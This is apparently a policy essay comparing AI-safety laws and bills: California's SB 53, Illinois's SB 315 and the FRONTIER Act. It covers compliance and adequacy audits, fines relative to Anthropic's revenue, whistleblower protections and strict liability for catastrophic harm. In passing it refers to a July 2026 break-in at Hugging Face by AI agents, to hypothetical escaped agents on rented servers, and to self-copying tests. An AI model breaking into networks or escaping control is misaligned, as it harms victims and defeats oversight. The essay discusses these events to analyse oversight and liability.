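American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone may speak. In 1999 a federal appeals panel found that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The export rules already exempt widely disseminated software, an exemption that the *Harvard Law Review* essay connects to free-speech values. The customer who sued in June also argued that the models and their output are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects.

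A government would reply that it was regulating what a machine does, such as breaking into a network, rather than any opinion it expresses. That argument is strongest for data centres and training runs, where nobody is yet communicating anything to the public. It is weaker for a chatbot's answers, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to treat them as protected speech. It is weakest for publishing weights, because that resembles publishing source code.

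Procedural safeguards can also make a restraint easier to defend in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and to bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft has roughly that structure. A conventional licence does not, because it requires the developer to prove that its model is safe. Such a licence would be easiest to challenge when applied to open weights.

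## Audits, penalties and liability

California and Illinois hold AI developers to certain promises rather than licensing their models. Whether a developer keeps those promises depends on how likely someone is to notice a breach and how much it would cost the developer.

### Publication alone

SB 53 relies mainly on publication, which lets anyone compare a large developer's conduct with its safety framework.

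Within six weeks of California's new AI safety law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cybersecurity, and the framework called for extra protection against deception and sabotage at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It believed this model could not, but admitted that it had no definitive test for that ability.

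The Midas Project could make this claim only because OpenAI had published the framework and a safety report on the model. But most of the evidence about the model's autonomy was inside the company, so outsiders could not settle the dispute. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, had warned that without outside verification California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, a draft of SB 53 required an annual audit, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law did not include the audit requirement.

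### Auditing compliance

Illinois kept the idea in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It is the first state law to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include following its own framework and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk. The report must also explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

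The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The state receives the same redacted copy. The developer could therefore black out the details that explain a deviation, if it could justify doing so to protect something like a trade secret.

A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for the ability to copy itself, and the test consists of one ten-minute attempt. The auditor would confirm that the company ran the test and have no reason to object. The audit also gives the company a reason to promise less next year. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. SB 315 adds an auditor to check that the company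 is honest, but the company still chooses the plan.

### Auditing adequacy

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's. Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their frameworks, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. In the self-copying example, this verifier would ask whether ten minutes was long enough to find out anything.

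| | SB 53 | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The public and the attorney general | An auditor hired by the developer | A licensed verifier hired by the developer |
| Main question | Has the company kept its promises? | Has the company kept its promises? | Are its safeguards adequate? |
| How often | No schedule | Yearly from 2028 | At least every six months |
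| What officials receive | Published documents and confidential summaries | A redacted report | The verifier's report, at the same time as the developer |

To judge adequacy, a verifier needs a standard. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website asks whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, a model passes if

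B > p × L,

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of catastrophe and L the loss it would cause. Take a model worth $50 billion to society and a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion. The model passes at a probability of one in 1,000, because the expected loss is $10 billion, and fails at one in 100, because the expected loss is $100 billion. Nobody can yet tell those two probabilities apart. Uuk and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on loss of control, declined to give any probability at all.

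The test also does not consider whether a further safeguard would be worth its cost, and better measurement would not fix that. Suppose the probability really is one in 1,000 and a $20 million safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would save $5 billion in expected losses, but the model passes without it. A court deciding whether the company had been negligent would consider that safeguard, because negligence law compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. The Commerce Department could perhaps add this comparison through its minimum requirements for assessments.

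After an unfavourable report, the developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier concludes that a new capability invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must send a supplemental report within a week. This matters for models that change between six-monthly reports.

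The bill does not, however, directly penalise inadequate safeguards. It sets fines for refusing access or failing to hire a verifier, but not for ignoring the verifier's advice. The department's regulations might make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise, a company with poor safeguards would mainly risk damage to its reputation, unless the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must refer such a case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days.

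### Access to models inside the company

A check limited to public products would have missed the research model behind most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. SB 315 gives the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit. The word clearly covers documents, but a company might dispute whether it also lets an auditor run an unreleased model. The company may also insist that auditors read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers a clearer right of access to staff and systems as well as records, and would require their assessments to cover internal use. Verifiers would also have to describe in their report any material limits the company placed on their work.

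These rights would be a considerable change. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies use less non-public information than audits in older industries do. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking that would remain reliable despite deception. An annual visit to read documents is much closer to the first level.

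Illinois has also adopted California's rule that companies must send officials a quarterly summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that made no assessment that quarter might have nothing to send. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, but the company decides how often. Officials cannot tell from the summary alone what the company left out, but a verifier could compare it with the company's logs.

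### Employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a summary omitted something. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whom Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes as responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Illinois uses almost the same definition. In the July case, an engineer who maintained the overloaded internal service could have seen the agents' messages before the safety staff did, but that engineer's job might not fit the definition. General whistleblower laws might still protect the engineer. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

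An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). A senior engineer who expects to lose valuable shares along with the job may decide that this remedy is not enough.

Both states require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. In Illinois, the company must update the employee on its investigation every month and its directors every quarter, leaving out any director the employee has accused. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over disclosure, audits and incident reports, but state protection for employees would probably survive. The European Commission's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with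 AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* by the Chinese journalist 高 (2026).

### Who would do the auditing

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. It suggests that developers consider firms that already audit cybersecurity and could learn what else they need by 2028.

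Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the following year. Investigators can also depend on developers in less obvious ways. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the July break-in used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the attackers. This does not make METR's findings wrong, but few non-profit groups could have paid for the work themselves, and a ban on financial interests might not cover free credits. States could instead charge developers a fee and pay the investigators directly. Illinois will already charge large developers to cover the cost of administering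 its law.

People also move between the two sides. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on California's law, was written partly by someone who has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

California is trying to increase the supply of AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on how verification organisations can assess AI models and another creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The state has until January 2028 to certify its first verifiers, so they will have no track record when the Illinois audits begin.

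The FRONTIER Act tries to protect verifiers' independence through their licences. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were. If a developer's safeguards turned out to be inadequate, its verifier would lose its licence unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report every doubt, and perhaps to report too many. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue a verifier, because the bill makes verifiers immune except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

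Some in the industry dislike the whole approach. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the "aggressive auditing regime" in a similar bipartisan proposal. Access to unreleased models creates a security risk, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief might steal them from. On-site review reduces this risk but slows audits.

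### What a violation costs

In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The quarter has 92 days, so that is

$17 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day.

The table compares the maximum fines with that figure. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the limit for SB 53 and expressly covers a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

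| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Equivalent for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
| SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and audit duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.5 per cent of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day | 5 per cent |
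| AI Kill Switch Act, most duties | $2 million a day | 1 per cent |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency orders | $20 million a day | 11 per cent |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 11 days of an average year's revenue |

The table leaves out the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose fine of $1 million a day is a minimum rather than a maximum.

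Fixed fines take a larger share of revenue from the smaller companies that a law covers. A developer just above California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the same $1 million fine equals more than 17 hours of its revenue.

For a company of Anthropic's size, the state fines are small compared with the value of an early release. If keeping a promise in its framework delayed a new model by 30 days, and that model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, the delay would cost nearly $280 million in sales. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that, even if it were certain. California's attorney general could argue that one episode involved several violations, since the penalty clause does not explain how to count them, but it would take hundreds of violations for the fines to match the lost sales. A public finding that the company had broken its safety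 promises might cost it more than the fine, if customers and investors cared.

Emergency orders raise the same problem on a larger scale. If a shutdown order stopped all of Anthropic's sales, obeying would cost about $185 million a day in revenue, while disobeying would cost at most $20 million a day in fines under the AI Kill Switch Act. The real gap would be smaller, because an order would probably cover only one model and the company would save the computing costs of serving it. Still, the fine alone is not enough, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill also lets the Secretary of Homeland Security ask the attorney general to go to court. The FRONTIER Act goes further by making wilful violation of an emergency order punishable by up to ten years in prison, a penalty that executives cannot pass on to shareholders as they can a fine.

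The maximum European fine is a percentage of turnover in the preceding financial year, so it lags behind a growing company's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that was typical of the year, the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $168 million, less than one day of its revenue by then. For a company with steady sales, the same percentage would equal about 11 days of revenue.

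### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was looking into the Midas Project's allegation, and no fine under SB 53 appears to have followed. In September the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic a matter of "all hands on deck" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). In November he sued over OpenAI's Hugging Face attack. Bonta must also publish his own annual reports under SB 53 from January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's law takes effect that month, and most of the Illinois duties start a year later.

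The European Commission has begun to use its powers over providers, but it does not appear to have recalled a model or fined a provider under them so far. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told reporters it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

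That may reflect a small staff as much as caution. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the Commission's model evaluation unit at 36 people. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July attack from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A request for documents is a sensible first step for a small office, and it gives the office something to compare with a company's later account.

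The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need an AI law to compare what a company told customers about safety with what the company did. As with SB 53, this approach doesn't reach a company that promised little, because that company hasn't deceived anyone.

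### Liability after the harm

Under liability law, a court decides after an accident who caused it and how much harm it did, so no one has to measure capability, autonomy, goals or oversight in advance. A company that expects to pay damages has a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of, and it knows its own systems best.

Victims can already sue under general law, though a developer's violation of SB 53 or SB 315 does not by itself give them a claim. To show negligence, they must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict product liability, they don't have to prove carelessness, but they usually have to prove that the product was defective. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges both a defective design and a failure to warn. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*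 (2026) reports that the state attorney general's ten-count suit also includes a strict liability claim. Proving a defect would be particularly hard after a loss of control, because nobody can read a model's goals from its weights and the developer holds the training records.

The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) would make the developer of a frontier model liable for any catastrophic harm the model causes, however careful the developer was. The Institute compares AI development to blasting or storing explosives, for which courts have long imposed such liability. Harm would count as catastrophic if it included at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over 12 months. A developer could not defend itself by arguing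 that the model "acted on its own". The bill would also void contracts in which a developer makes its customers cover the cost.

#### Who caused it

Victims would still have to show which model caused the harm, which Hugging Face could not have done when it detected the July attack. If an escaped agent ran on rented servers and nobody could identify it, there would be no one to sue. Often more than one company contributes to the harm, for example when one developer builds on another's model. The bill makes every frontier developer in that chain liable for the full amount, so a victim can collect from any of them and the developers then divide the cost. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. This is a heavy burden for open-weight developers because they cannot recall a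 published model, but for the same reason they need to consider the danger before publishing.

The bill exempts businesses that use AI models. A company that gave an agent unsupervised access to a power grid would not be liable under the new rule. It could still be sued for negligence under existing law, and the developer would have a reason to restrict what customers could let its agents do.

#### Companies that cannot pay

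The threat of damages works only up to what a company can pay. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer's expected payment is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

one-twentieth of the harm. A developer that thought only of its own money would spend too little on safety. The model bill applies only to very large harms, where this problem is worst.

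Legislators could require developers to carry insurance, as American law does for the owners of nuclear power stations. An insurer would have to estimate the risk to set a premium, so someone would still need to measure it in advance. But the insurer would have its own money at stake and could demand an inspection before covering a model. The Institute itself argues that some AI failures could do more damage than any insurer could absorb, so a government, and therefore taxpayers, would probably have to cover the largest losses.

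#### Harms too large to compensate

The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no reason to prevent a catastrophe that no court would survive. One proposed solution is to make companies pay more for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Suppose a type of failure usually does $1 billion of damage, but about once in 100 times would do $1 trillion of damage, which nobody could compensate. Adding roughly $10 billion to the damages in each ordinary case would make the developer pay for the whole risk. A judge would have to estimate the one-in-100 chance, but would have evidence from a real accident.

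That approach needs a low threshold. The July attack apparently fell well below the model bill's threshold, so Hugging Face would probably have had to rely on ordinary law.
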